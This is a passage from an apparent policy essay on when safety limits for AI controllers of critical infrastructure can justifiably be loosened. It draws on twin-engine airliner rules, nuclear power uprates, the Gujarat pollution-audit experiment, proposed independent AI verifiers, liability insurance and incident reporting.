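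Anthropic's usage data avoid much of this bias because they include cautious users as well as permissive ones. Even among experienced users, more than half of sessions involved some manual approval. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more independence than people were giving them. But these users were mostly software developers choosing their own settings, often for work they could undo. No similar record appears to exist for the companies that run power grids, factories or taxi fleets, so nobody knows how many of them have kept limits that would be profitable to loosen.

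## When is loosening a guarantee justified?

A ban on all loosening would have stopped Google from letting its AI control cooling directly, and Anthropic from replacing checks by overworked people with a better automated check. It would also keep each limit tied to what people believed when they wrote it, usually with little operating experience.

From 1974, for example, US nuclear operators usually had to assume that a reactor was running at 102 per cent of its licensed power when they calculated whether its emergency cooling could cope with an accident. Travers (2000), in *Final Rule*, reports that the NRC searched its records a quarter of a century later and couldn't find out why the margin was 2 per cent.

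Too much caution costs money, as the strict cap on the invented power line does, and it can also lead to deaths. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers, and 90 per cent fewer than people driving the latest cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). A limit that kept such cars off half a city's streets would leave more passengers with human drivers, and some of those passengers would get hurt.

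Keeping a limit fixed also encourages people to bypass it, as German metalworkers did with machine guards that interfered with necessary jobs. In the nuclear case, one company obtained an exemption from the 2 per cent rule in 1999, and several others planned to request one. The NRC changed the rule partly to avoid granting exemptions one by one.

So some limits should be loosened, but the operator still has to show that the new limit is safe enough. The easiest evidence to offer is that nothing has gone wrong so far.

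### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a controller fails at a constant average rate of λ times an hour. Its chance of running for N hours without a failure is e^(−λN), which falls to 5 per cent when λ is about 3/N. After N hours without a failure, an engineer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/N. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that if the true rate were above this bound, the controller would get through the test without a failure at most 5 per cent of the time. To say that the rate is 95 per cent likely to be below the bound, the engineer would also need to have estimated, before the test, how likely each rate was.

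A year (8,760 hours) without a failure supports only a failure rate below about three a year, or 1 in 2,900 hours. On the earlier figures, the hypothetical line under its strict cap should cause about one blackout in 15 million hours. To show even a rate below 1 in 10 million hours, one controller would have to run without a failure for 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result by starting from an observer's beliefs. Someone who knows nothing about a system except that it has run N hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running another N. They concluded that nobody can be confident that failures are extremely rare without strong grounds for believing so before the test. In one of their examples, an engineer who wants a median time to failure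 of a million hours but can test for only a thousand has to believe in the million hours more or less from the start.

A formal proof can supply some of those grounds because it covers situations that no test has reached, but only to the extent that its world model is accurate.

### What fleets, near misses and better models add

A fleet collects operating hours faster than a single controller does, and 3,400 identical controllers would accumulate about 30 million in a year. But they would all have run through the same winter, and if it was mild, their record would be little use for judging how they would perform in a hard one.

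Self-driving cars show how much operating experience a fleet can accumulate. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a calculation by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate matches that of human drivers. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Susan Paddock, a RAND researcher, said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that even 10 million miles wouldn't support statistical conclusions about safety. Waymo alone passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026.

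Paddock was too pessimistic about injuries, which are much more common than deaths. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which Kusano and colleagues needed only 7.1 million miles to find that Waymo's cars had 80 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers.

Near misses are more common still. On the invented line, an overload is a near miss for a blackout, and the operator can count overloads within months. Converting that count into a risk of blackouts relies on the world model's assumption that one overload hour in 5,000 causes a blackout. Counting overloads doesn't test that assumption.

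Engineers can test some parts of a model directly. For example, they could heat a spare length of cable to measure how far it sags at a higher load, without putting the grid at risk. The result can justify a new limit much sooner than years of uneventful operation would.

### Hours run under the old limit

An AI that has kept its planned flows below 876 megawatts for ten years has no experience of planning flows of 934 megawatts. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much old evidence is worth after conditions change. In its example, a self-driving car has driven in winter without failing and will now drive in summer. The assessor is 90 per cent sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Under cautious assumptions about everything else, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios could replace only about 120 summer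 ones.

An operator who loosens a limit is in a weaker position than that, because the new conditions are usually more dangerous than the old ones. New software causes a similar difficulty even when the limit stays the same. According to Littlewood and Strigini, running the system for a long time without seeing a new fault seems to be the only way to become confident that a software fix hasn't introduced one.

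The grid AI's forecasting errors probably don't depend much on the cap, so ten years of data on them are about as useful for judging a new cap as for judging the old one. But the old records contain very little about how the line and its protective switches hold up under 150 overload hours a year.

An operator can collect the missing evidence gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", a method developed by Bishop and colleagues for self-driving cars. The operator starts with a small deployment to limit the harm if the system is worse than expected. The operator then expands the deployment as safe operation supports stronger predictions about the next period.

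Meanwhile, the operator should keep measuring against the original limit. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives an example in which a machine-learning system guides a taxiing aircraft, and someone relaxes the rule for disengaging it, so the aircraft can stray further before that happens. The paper recommends still counting failures by the original rule. It also shows that the estimated risk can exceed its target before anyone is harmed.

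### Twin-engine airliners

Aviation regulators have loosened one safety limit in stages over decades. If one engine fails on a twin-engine airliner, the plane has to reach an airport on the remaining engine, so regulators limit how far it may fly from one. In 1936, US operators of aircraft with two piston engines needed landing fields at least every 100 miles. In 1953 the limit became 60 minutes' flying time on one engine, according to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008).

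Jet engines proved much more reliable, and airlines pressed the FAA to let twin-engine planes fly more direct routes. The FAA allowed them to fly up to 75 minutes from an airport in the Caribbean in 1977, then 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. The scheme became known as ETOPS, now short for "extended operations". The FAA decided which aircraft qualified using the rate at which their engines shut down in flight. A single shutdown is a near miss for losing both engines, and single shutdowns happen often enough to measure.

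The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* gives the current thresholds. The last column of the table is a calculation that assumes the engines fail independently.

| Longest permitted flight to an airport on one engine | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance that the second engine fails on the way |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 17,000 |
| Over 180 minutes (240 in this calculation) | 0.01 | 1 in 25,000 |

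At each step the aircraft is allowed to fly further from an airport, but the chance of losing the second engine on the way to one falls. The real chance is higher than the table's figures, because contaminated fuel or the same maintenance mistake on both engines could stop them both.

Under the standard route to approval, that type of aircraft and engine must already have run for 250,000 engine-hours worldwide. Over that many hours, an engine type at the threshold shutdown rate for 120-minute operations would have about 12 shutdowns, and one at the 180-minute threshold would have 5. Airlines originally also needed a year's experience of 120-minute operations before moving to 180.

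The FAA can withdraw its permission or require repairs if it finds an unsafe condition, by issuing a binding order called an airworthiness directive. It also monitors the shutdown rate of the world fleet, and if the rate rises above the target, it asks the manufacturers how they will bring it down. According to the FAA (2007), extended flights by twin-engine planes grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level.

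The FAA also made exceptions. In 2000, at the industry's request, it allowed flights in the North Pacific to go up to 207 minutes from an alternate airport when weather or airport conditions ruled out staying within the normal 180. Starting with the Boeing 777, it let manufacturers use design analysis and testing in place of service experience, and it has approved most later airline applications without requiring the year of experience. The falling shutdown rate suggests that engines stayed reliable despite these exceptions, but it can't show whether each exception was justified.

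### Raising the power of nuclear plants

The NRC loosened its 2 per cent allowance because measurement had improved. Operators calculate a reactor's power largely from the flow of water into its steam generators, and new ultrasonic meters were expected to measure that flow more accurately. Since 2000, operators have been able to replace the 2 per cent with a smaller uncertainty if they can justify it. In an example from the NRC (2007), a plant reduces its uncertainty to 0.5 per cent and raises its licensed power by 1.5 per cent. The safety analysis still assumes about 102 per cent of the original power, so the plant gains output only by measuring more accurately. The grid AI similarly planned for higher flows after its forecasts improved.

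Under the new rule, each operator has to apply for a licence amendment and justify its figure before raising a plant's power. For example, the NRC let Duke Energy raise the output of a reactor from 1,167 to 1,187 megawatts, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Approves Measurement-Related Uprate at Duke Energy’s Catawba Reactor*. The industry's trade body also wanted to let plants with errors above 2 per cent offset them against caution elsewhere in the analysis, but the NRC refused. All the people who commented on the proposed rule came from the industry and supported it.

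Crossflow, one of the new meters, was less accurate than its makers claimed. Operators could use it to justify higher licensed power. They could also use it to correct older meters that had become fouled, which let them run closer to their existing limit. The second use needed no NRC review. The Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois began correcting their meters this way in 1999. The NRC's *Morning Report for March 4, 2004* (2004) says their owner concluded in 2003 that Crossflow's readings could let the reactors exceed their licensed power. Thirty US reactors were using Crossflow, 17 to correct older meters without NRC review and 13 for approved power increases.

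The NRC's *SRXB Hot Topics* (2007) attributes excess power at six plants to Crossflow. Some plants had run up to a few per cent over their limits. The NRC judged that this made little difference to safety, because the accident analyses had large margins elsewhere. One fault it found was the assumption that laboratory calibration would hold in a working plant, another case of evidence that didn't transfer to new conditions.

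Fort Calhoun, a plant in Nebraska, easily reversed the increase in its power limit. The NRC approved a rise from 1,500 to 1,524 megawatts of heat in January 2004, but the owner learned of the possible error before using the higher limit. In May the owner asked for the old limit back and got it within a week, Nuclear Engineering International reports. The NRC took much longer to act on the Crossflow meter. Its staff concluded in January 2003 that Byron and Braidwood had run above their limits, according to an NRC chronology, but the agency didn't suspend its approval of the meter until September 2007, and then only for new uses.

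### A test for loosening

Both changes followed commercial pressure, so a profit motive doesn't show that a change is wrong. More useful questions are whether the criterion was set beforehand, whether new safety evidence supported the change, whether someone without a stake made the decision, and whether the change was reversible.

| Change | Criterion fixed beforehand? | New safety evidence? | Decided by someone without a stake? | Reversible? |
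|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twins allowed 180 minutes | Yes | Yes, measured shutdown rates | Yes, the FAA | Yes |
| Approved nuclear power increases | Partly | Yes, though one meter was flawed | Yes, the NRC | Yes, but slowly for the flawed meter |
| Crossflow used to correct older meters | Partly, through the NRC's approval of the meter | Yes, but flawed | No, each plant's owner | Yes, but only after about four years at Byron |
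| NASA accepts O-ring erosion | No | Weak, a calculation and a laboratory test | No, NASA and its contractor | Yes, but NASA kept flying |
| JPMorgan adopts a new risk model | No | Weak, limited testing | No, the bank | Yes, after about three months |

The criterion for loosening a limit can be newer than the limit. Nobody in 1953 could have said how reliable jet engines should be before twin-engine planes were allowed to cross the Atlantic. But someone should set the criterion before seeing the results that an applicant wants to rely on. NASA instead set its criterion for the O-rings after seeing the results.

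Barkett and colleagues suggest a related test for AI companies' safety policies, based on when the policies are revised. Revisions should follow new safety information if a company is learning, and competitive events if it is drifting, in which case the wording should also become more permissive over time. Barkett and colleagues call this a partial test, and it suits a long series of revisions better than a single decision.

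Judging a single decision by its timing alone could give the wrong answer. The FAA let twin-engine aircraft fly up to 120 minutes from a diversion airport when airlines wanted to use them on routes to Europe, which could look like giving in to economic pressure. But an engine that shut down too often didn't qualify, however much an airline wanted the route. A regulator that follows safety evidence should also sometimes tighten limits, as the FAA did in 2007, when it extended many of its rules for these flights (ETOPS) to passenger aircraft with three or four engines after its data showed that they diverted about as often as twins.

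Barkett and colleagues also want AI companies to show positive evidence of safety before each stage of a deployment, and to give the power to halt it to people who don't decide when to ship. This is close to requiring new safety evidence and an independent decision. But a change can meet all four conditions and still set the wrong number, because somebody has to weigh the benefits against the remaining risk and may misjudge them.

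### A request to raise the cap

Suppose the operator of the invented power line asks its regulator to raise the overload cap from 0.1 to 1 per cent. In three years the line has had no blackouts and nine overload hours, as the model predicted. A company will build a data centre at the far end of the line if the cap goes up by the end of the month.

The three years without a blackout are almost worthless as evidence. They rule out only rates above about one blackout a year, and the model predicts about one every 170 years under the new cap.

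The forecasting records are much more useful because the operator can check the model against them without loosening the guarantee. If the model is right, about 90 of the 9,000 congested hours should have had forecast errors large enough to cause an overload under the new cap. If the operator counts 88, the prediction of 30 overload hours a year looks sound.

The operator also has to show how often an overload causes a blackout. On the earlier figures, the new cap benefits society only if fewer than about one overload hour in 3,000 causes one. The model uses a rate of one in 5,000, but nine harmless overload hours are too few to rule out a rate above one in four. The operator would need to test the line and its protective switches, which it hasn't done.

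The request therefore lacks the safety evidence that matters most. Nobody fixed a criterion in advance, and a contract set the deadline. The regulator has no stake in the outcome, but it would rely on the operator's analysis. The decision would also be hard to reverse once the data centre depended on the extra power.

The regulator should refuse this request, but it could reasonably offer a trial. It would first state what the tests of the line must show. If the line passed, the operator could use the 1 per cent cap for a year, provided the data centre agreed to cut its demand whenever the old cap required it. The cap would return to 0.1 per cent afterwards unless the results justified an extension. The regulator could also stop the trial early if the line exceeded 45 overload hours, because that would happen less than 1 per cent of the time if the model were right.

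## Who should check the operator, and who should pay the checker?

The regulator in the last example would have had to rely on the operator's analysis of the line. It could ask for an outside expert to check that analysis, but an expert who depends on the operator for work has a reason to approve it. The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in India, where researchers changed how auditors got work and pay and measured whether they reported more honestly.

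### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit from an outside firm. Each factory originally chose its auditor and negotiated the fee. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

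The state regulator already certified every audit team, barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable.

In 2009 and 2010, the experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers changed nothing for 240 of them, but for the other 233 they picked the auditor at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy, with 52,500 rupees for the more accurate half of the auditors and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter.

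Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the plants that still chose their own auditors. For airborne particles, those auditors had reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit, but in the repeat readings 59 per cent were above it. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the ordinary audit readings falsely showed compliance. The reform cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring better auditors.

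The factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.4, and it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11.

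Most of the reduction from honest audits came from the dirtiest plants, where the regulator was prepared to act on the results. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues link this pattern to the penalties imposed by the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it exceeded the limit by less than 50 per cent.

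The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they couldn't measure how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they didn't randomise its timing. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still take a bribe. A reputation for leniency would still attract clients if auditors weren't assigned at random.

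The same project also tested more frequent inspections by the regulator. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports, as a preliminary result, that doubling inspections from two to four a year led to more citations but no significant fall in pollution.

### What happened when Gujarat extended the reform

Gujarat's regulator approved the new system in 2012 and introduced it in 2015, after a court agreed. Software now assigns the auditors at random, and factories pay a fixed amount for each audit, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that the regulator still hadn't introduced the repeat readings, which compare the audit reports with actual pollution. Its officials read the reports instead.

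In 2022, India's national auditor reviewed the scheme's reports on 26 industrial units. CAG of India's *Other important issues* describes mismatches between the auditors' air readings and those from the regulator's inspections and automatic monitors. Only six reports calculated total emissions, and five of those had errors. The reports weren't public, so outsiders couldn't have spotted the problems. The review didn't repeat the original experiment, so it can't show whether false reporting had returned to its old level.

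The regulator was also short of staff. Between 2007–08 and 2019–20, the number of permits it had granted under three of the main sets of rules more than tripled, while the number of samples it analysed rose by only a quarter.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the reform but kept letting factories certify themselves. The national government went further in August 2025, when the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued audit rules that require auditors to be assigned randomly and bar those with a financial interest in a project. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also list company-commissioned audits among an auditor's roles, so it is unclear how widely random assignment will apply.

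### Licensed verifiers for AI

Several US proposals would create outside checkers for AI developers. Under the most popular model, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which compete to certify that developers meet them. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains the case for this model. Legislators understand advanced AI less well than the companies building it, and fixed rules soon go out of date, while private verifiers would be closer to the technology. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* adds that the government can't run the necessary tests itself because they don't exist yet.

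| Measure | What it does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, US Congress | Would make the largest AI developers hire a licensed IVO | Introduced in July 2026, with no sign that it has become law |
| SB 813, California | Would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met a private body's standards | Failed in the 2026 session |
| Connecticut's AI law | Lets the state approve up to five IVOs, whose certification would help a company in court | Enacted in spring 2026 as a pilot lasting several years |

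Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). PolicyRisk reports that the strictest duties would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the sponsors, explains that an IVO would continually assess whether such a developer was keeping catastrophic risks acceptably low. Each violation of the law could cost up to $1 million per day. Large developers below those revenue and spending thresholds would need a yearly independent audit, according to BillTrack50.

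The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

These measures concern how AI developers manage risk. They don't target companies that run infrastructure with verified controllers, and a grid company wouldn't become a frontier AI developer by buying such a controller. But legislators writing a law for grid operators would face the same decision about who hires the verifier.

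### Who picks the verifier?

LawAI's main objection to these proposals is that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by requiring verifiers to show independence from the AI industry to get a licence, which they could lose if they stopped being independent. But Gujarat's regulator also certified its auditors and could strike them off, and their reports were still badly wrong.

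| System | Who chooses the checker? | Who sets the fee? | Who checks the checker's work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the reform | The factory | The factory and auditor | The regulator, mostly as a formality |
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | Researchers | Engineers, who repeat a fifth of the readings |
| Gujarat since 2015 | Software, at random | Fixed in advance | Officials, who read the reports (as of 2019) |
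| FRONTIER Act | The developer, from licensed verifiers | Probably the developer and verifier | The federal government |

AI verifiers might have more to lose from a false report than Gujarat's auditors did, because they would have a few famous clients and much more public attention. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can matter more in a concentrated market, but point out that it hasn't kept reporting reliable in the US. A verifier with few possible clients also has more reason to fear losing one.

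OpenAI has endorsed compulsory outside audits (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*), but its version gives developers more control. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* calls it the weakest of three leading proposals because developers would hire their own auditors, with no government licensing system. Fathom, a nonprofit, is the main backer of the IVO model, so it has a stake in the comparison.

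The organisations that already assess AI have similar problems with money. Many are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess, according to a plan for funding them published in Tech Policy Press. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded an institute called AVERI to promote independent audits. By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million, including donations from non-executive employees of AI companies (Fortune, 2026). Those donors may want tougher audits, but a permanent system would need income that didn't depend on goodwill.

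Altiorem's *Frontier AI auditing* summarises one proposal by researchers for auditing AI companies. Auditors would examine the whole organisation instead of a single model, monitor it continuously, and disclose their conflicts of interest. At present, assessors mostly rely on public information or on limited access that the developer controls. Better access would make audits more accurate, but wouldn't remove the auditor's incentive to please the client.

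The government could also do the checking itself. ARI (2026), a US advocacy group with no connection to the British funder ARIA, wants federal examiners to test models and inspect developers from the outset. Private verifiers could assist later, but only the government could impose binding consequences. This would remove the verifier's commercial conflict of interest, but the government would need enough skilled examiners. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a weakness in one proposed framework, which requires a federal evaluation before release but lets a developer go ahead if the evaluators miss their deadline. If the evaluators were short of staff, models could be released without an evaluation.

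For a grid controller, the regulator could instead assign a licensed checker at random and set the fee. The operator could still pay the checker, as Gujarat's factories do, as long as it couldn't choose the checker or negotiate the fee. Assignments should probably last several years, because a checker needs time to understand a grid's world model. Duflo and colleagues suggest the same for financial auditors, who have to learn each client's books.

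The regulator would also need a second team to repeat some of the checker's measurements. Suppose a checker falsifies the results for all ten of the power lines it is responsible for. If the second team has a one-in-five chance of visiting each line, it has about an 89 per cent chance of visiting at least one.

### Making the operator pay for accidents

Liability works differently, because it leaves the choice of safeguards to the company and makes it pay if they fail. In its comments on a California policy report, LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argues that liability rises automatically with the risk, and that AI companies are often best placed to find cheap ways to reduce it. On the earlier figures, an operator that paid more than about 37 per cent of the cost of a blackout would lose money by moving from the 0.1 to the 5 per cent cap. (This includes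 the income it would lose when the line tripped.)

Current US law often stops short of that. According to an article in Noema, AI developers are generally liable only if they failed to take a well-established precaution that the victims can prove would have prevented the harm. A formal guarantee could help victims of a grid failure prove this. If the operator had kept the old specification, an expert could run the old controller on the same data and see whether it would have prevented the overload.

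But even a strict law can't make a company pay more than it has. If an operator with only £40 million in assets is liable for the full £200 million cost of a blackout, it will still pay only a fifth.

Compulsory insurance would help with this, and LawAI prefers it to having developers choose their own certifiers. The operator would still choose its insurer, but an insurer that underestimated the risk would have to pay the claims itself, whereas a certifier that made the same mistake might lose only its reputation.

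Suppose the law requires insurance for the full cost of a blackout, and the insurer charges exactly the average loss it expects. On the earlier figures, the yearly premium would be £120,000 at the 0.1 per cent cap and £6 million at the 5 per cent cap. The operator would earn £3.5 million more under the looser cap but pay £5.9 million more for insurance, so it would have no reason to loosen the cap that far.

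### Can insurers price the risk?

That calculation assumes that the insurer knows how often overloads cause blackouts, which the example puts at one overload hour in 5,000. If the insurer knows only that the true rate is between one in 1,000 and one in 25,000, the fair premium at the 5 per cent cap could be anywhere from £1.2 million to £30 million. The operator would still gain by loosening the cap at the lower price, but might not be able to afford insurance at the higher one.

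Losses may also happen together. Suppose an insurer covers 100 lines at the 5 per cent cap, each with a 3 per cent chance of a blackout each year. It should expect about three blackouts a year, costing £600 million in total, and if the lines fail independently it will almost never face more than eight. But if all 100 use the same flawed world model, one storm could cause 100 blackouts and £20 billion in claims. The average yearly loss might be the same in both cases, but the shared flaw could bankrupt the insurer.

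Insurers are already pulling back from AI. An article in Tech Policy Press reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought permission from US authorities to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes the retreat mainly to a lack of information, because insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. If a law required AI insurance now, operators might therefore find that no one will sell it, or that the available policies exclude the worst accidents.

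Insurers haven't withdrawn completely. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, has launched a policy for small and medium-sized businesses that covers injuries caused by AI-controlled physical systems. One of HSB's examples is an AI-managed heating and cooling system that makes a floor slippery. Such accidents are much easier to insure than a blackout because they are small and mostly unrelated to one another.

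Insurers may also be tempted to approve risky customers. At the 5 per cent cap, an underwriter who charged too little for one line would have about a three-in-four chance of going ten years without a claim, the same odds the operator's manager had. A LawAI blog post by an employee of an AI insurance company raises the possibility that outside verification could become box-ticking.

Verification and insurance could still support each other. An August 2026 article in Fortune argues that the FRONTIER Act would give insurers a trusted outside assessment of catastrophic risk, which they currently lack. On the grid, a checker chosen by neither the insurer nor the operator could measure the risk, and the insurer could raise the premium when the risk increased. The government might have to cover losses above a set amount. If so, it should charge for that protection, because otherwise operators would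 again be taking risks at other people's expense.

### Reporting and investigating failures

Inspectors and insurers learn faster if operators tell them about near misses, but liability gives operators a reason not to. US aviation addresses this by separating reporting from punishment. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, controllers and mechanics on behalf of the FAA since 1976. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days.

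The NTSB investigates accidents separately from the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the company. It can't impose fines, and US law bars people suing for damages from using its conclusions about the cause as evidence. Its report on Uber's crash in Tempe gave far more detail than outsiders could have discovered, but the investigation began only after someone had died. Confidential reports about the car's delayed braking or about inattentive drivers might have exposed the problems earlier.

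The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents to a federal official. State attorneys general could opt to receive the reports too, and those who did could also seek penalties. This would help regulators enforce the law, but it differs from the aviation system and might discourage developers from volunteering information about near misses. ARI's framework would instead have developers file confidential quarterly disclosures, but only about their use of AI to automate research.

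Any reporting law must also define what counts as an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the US has no settled definition of a reportable "critical" cyber incident, four years after Congress passed a law requiring companies to report them. A formal specification would make incidents easier to define for a grid controller. The law could require the operator to report every overload, every takeover by the backup, and every instruction that bypassed the verifier, so the operator would not have to judge which ones were important.

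Collecting reports from many operators would reveal some risks quickly. On the earlier figures, 100 lines under the strict cap would have about 300 overload hours a year. If one overload hour in 50 trips a line, regulators would see about six trips a year and could soon test that estimate. But they would expect only one blackout in about 17 years, so investigators would also need to study why each trip didn't spread across the grid. A trip contained by a well-designed switch is much more reassuring than one that didn't spread because demand happened to be low.

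### What a machine-checkable certificate changes

In Gujarat, an honest audit cost more than a false one because someone had to visit the factory, take samples and pay a laboratory. For this reason, the researchers could afford to repeat only a fifth of the readings. Rerunning a proof checker is much cheaper, so a regulator could recheck every certificate whenever the controller or the specification changed.

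If software checks the proofs, the regulator could use its experts where judgement is necessary. Suppose it can pay for 200 days of expert work a year to oversee 20 power lines. The experts would have ten days for each line to test the world model against the real equipment and staff, and to look for gaps in the specification.

The experts would need to measure the actual flows themselves, because the operator's records could look suspicious when nothing was wrong. In Gujarat, 73 per cent of the ordinary audits for airborne particles reported pollution just below the legal limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it. Only 19 per cent of the repeat readings fell in that range, which showed that the auditors were inventing results. A profitable AI would also keep its planned flows just below the limit, as its operator wants, so the experts could not distinguish good control from false reporting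 using the records alone.

Publishing a detailed model of a power grid might help someone attack it. The assigned checkers could examine the full model in private, while the regulator published the tolerances, the checker's result and the number of overloads. Outsiders would learn more than they did in Gujarat, where the audit reports were not published, but they would have to trust the assigned checkers about the model.

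Verified controllers should be easier to check than the AI companies that the current bills cover. An IVO would have to judge a developer's governance and its plans for catastrophic risks, and nobody has a machine-checkable certificate for either. A grid controller with a formal guarantee has a written limit, a proof and a stream of measurements to compare with its predictions. An insurer could refuse to cover any hour when the controller ran without a valid certificate. It would still have to price the hours when the certificate was valid but the world model might be wrong.

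## How can changes to a guarantee be made hard without being made impossible?

An outside checker can catch an operator that has loosened its guarantee, but by then the AI may have run under the weaker limit for months. Stopping unjustified changes before they take effect would be safer, as long as justified ones can still get through. Four designs could help: an outside body sets the tolerance, regulators require approval for important changes, equipment rejects instructions that don't meet the approved specification, and the operator commits in advance to the evidence it must produce.

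### Who chooses the tolerance?

In October 2024 ARIA offered £3.4 million to fund two to six teams of social scientists and lawyers for up to 18 months from March 2025. It wanted to know how the public could deliberate over a safety specification, how to settle disagreements about acceptable risk, and how organisations that build such systems should govern themselves.

ARIA's call suggested societal risk curves, which are common in nuclear energy and aviation. These curves plot how often accidents happen against how many people they kill, so the public can tolerate occasional small accidents but insist that large ones be extremely rare.

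A similar curve could cover blackouts. Suppose a public consultation decides that the invented power line should cause a £200 million blackout no more than once in 500 years. The world model predicts one blackout for every 5,000 overload hours, so the line can be allowed ten overload hours a year, which gives a cap of about 0.33 per cent. The public would not have to discuss the cap itself. If the blackout limit applied to the whole grid, the cap on each line would tighten automatically as the grid grew. With two identical lines, each would be allowed five overload hours a year instead of ten.

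The cap still depends on the model, which is the weakness of this approach. If the operator persuaded the regulator that only one overload hour in 50,000 causes a blackout, the same public decision would permit a cap of 3.3 per cent.

ARIA also asked for mathematical ways to bargain over risk. On the earlier figures, raising the cap from 0.1 to 0.7 per cent would earn the operator £1.5 million a year and add about £0.7 million to the expected yearly cost of blackouts, of which customers would bear four-fifths. Together, the operator and customers would gain £0.8 million a year (ignoring the income lost when the line trips). The Nash bargaining solution, a standard method that maximises the product of both sides' gains, would split the £0.8 million equally. The operator would pay customers about £1 million a year, leaving each side £0.4 million better off. But the method depends on honest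 figures for what each side would gain or lose, and the operator would supply many of them.

ARIA funded six teams. For example, Markus Brill at the University of Warwick is studying how to combine people's safety preferences, and Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation is working on public deliberation over specifications. ARIA's page on the teams gives no results, and Ammann still listed the choice of acceptable risk as an open challenge in May 2026.

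### The braking margin on European trains

European railways already separate the company that supplies the braking data from the body that chooses the safety margin. The European Train Control System (ETCS) calculates several times a second how much distance a train needs to stop, and applies the emergency brake if the driver leaves it too late. European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) gives the formula for the braking that the system may rely on when a train's make-up is known in advance:

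guaranteed deceleration = normal deceleration × K_dry × [K_wet + w(1 − K_wet)]

The train company supplies the normal deceleration and both K values. K_dry allows for variation in the brakes on dry rails, and K_wet allows for the braking lost on slippery rails. The infrastructure manager, which runs the tracks, chooses the confidence level that K_dry must meet and the value of w, which ranges from 0 (the full wet-rail reduction) to 1 (no reduction).

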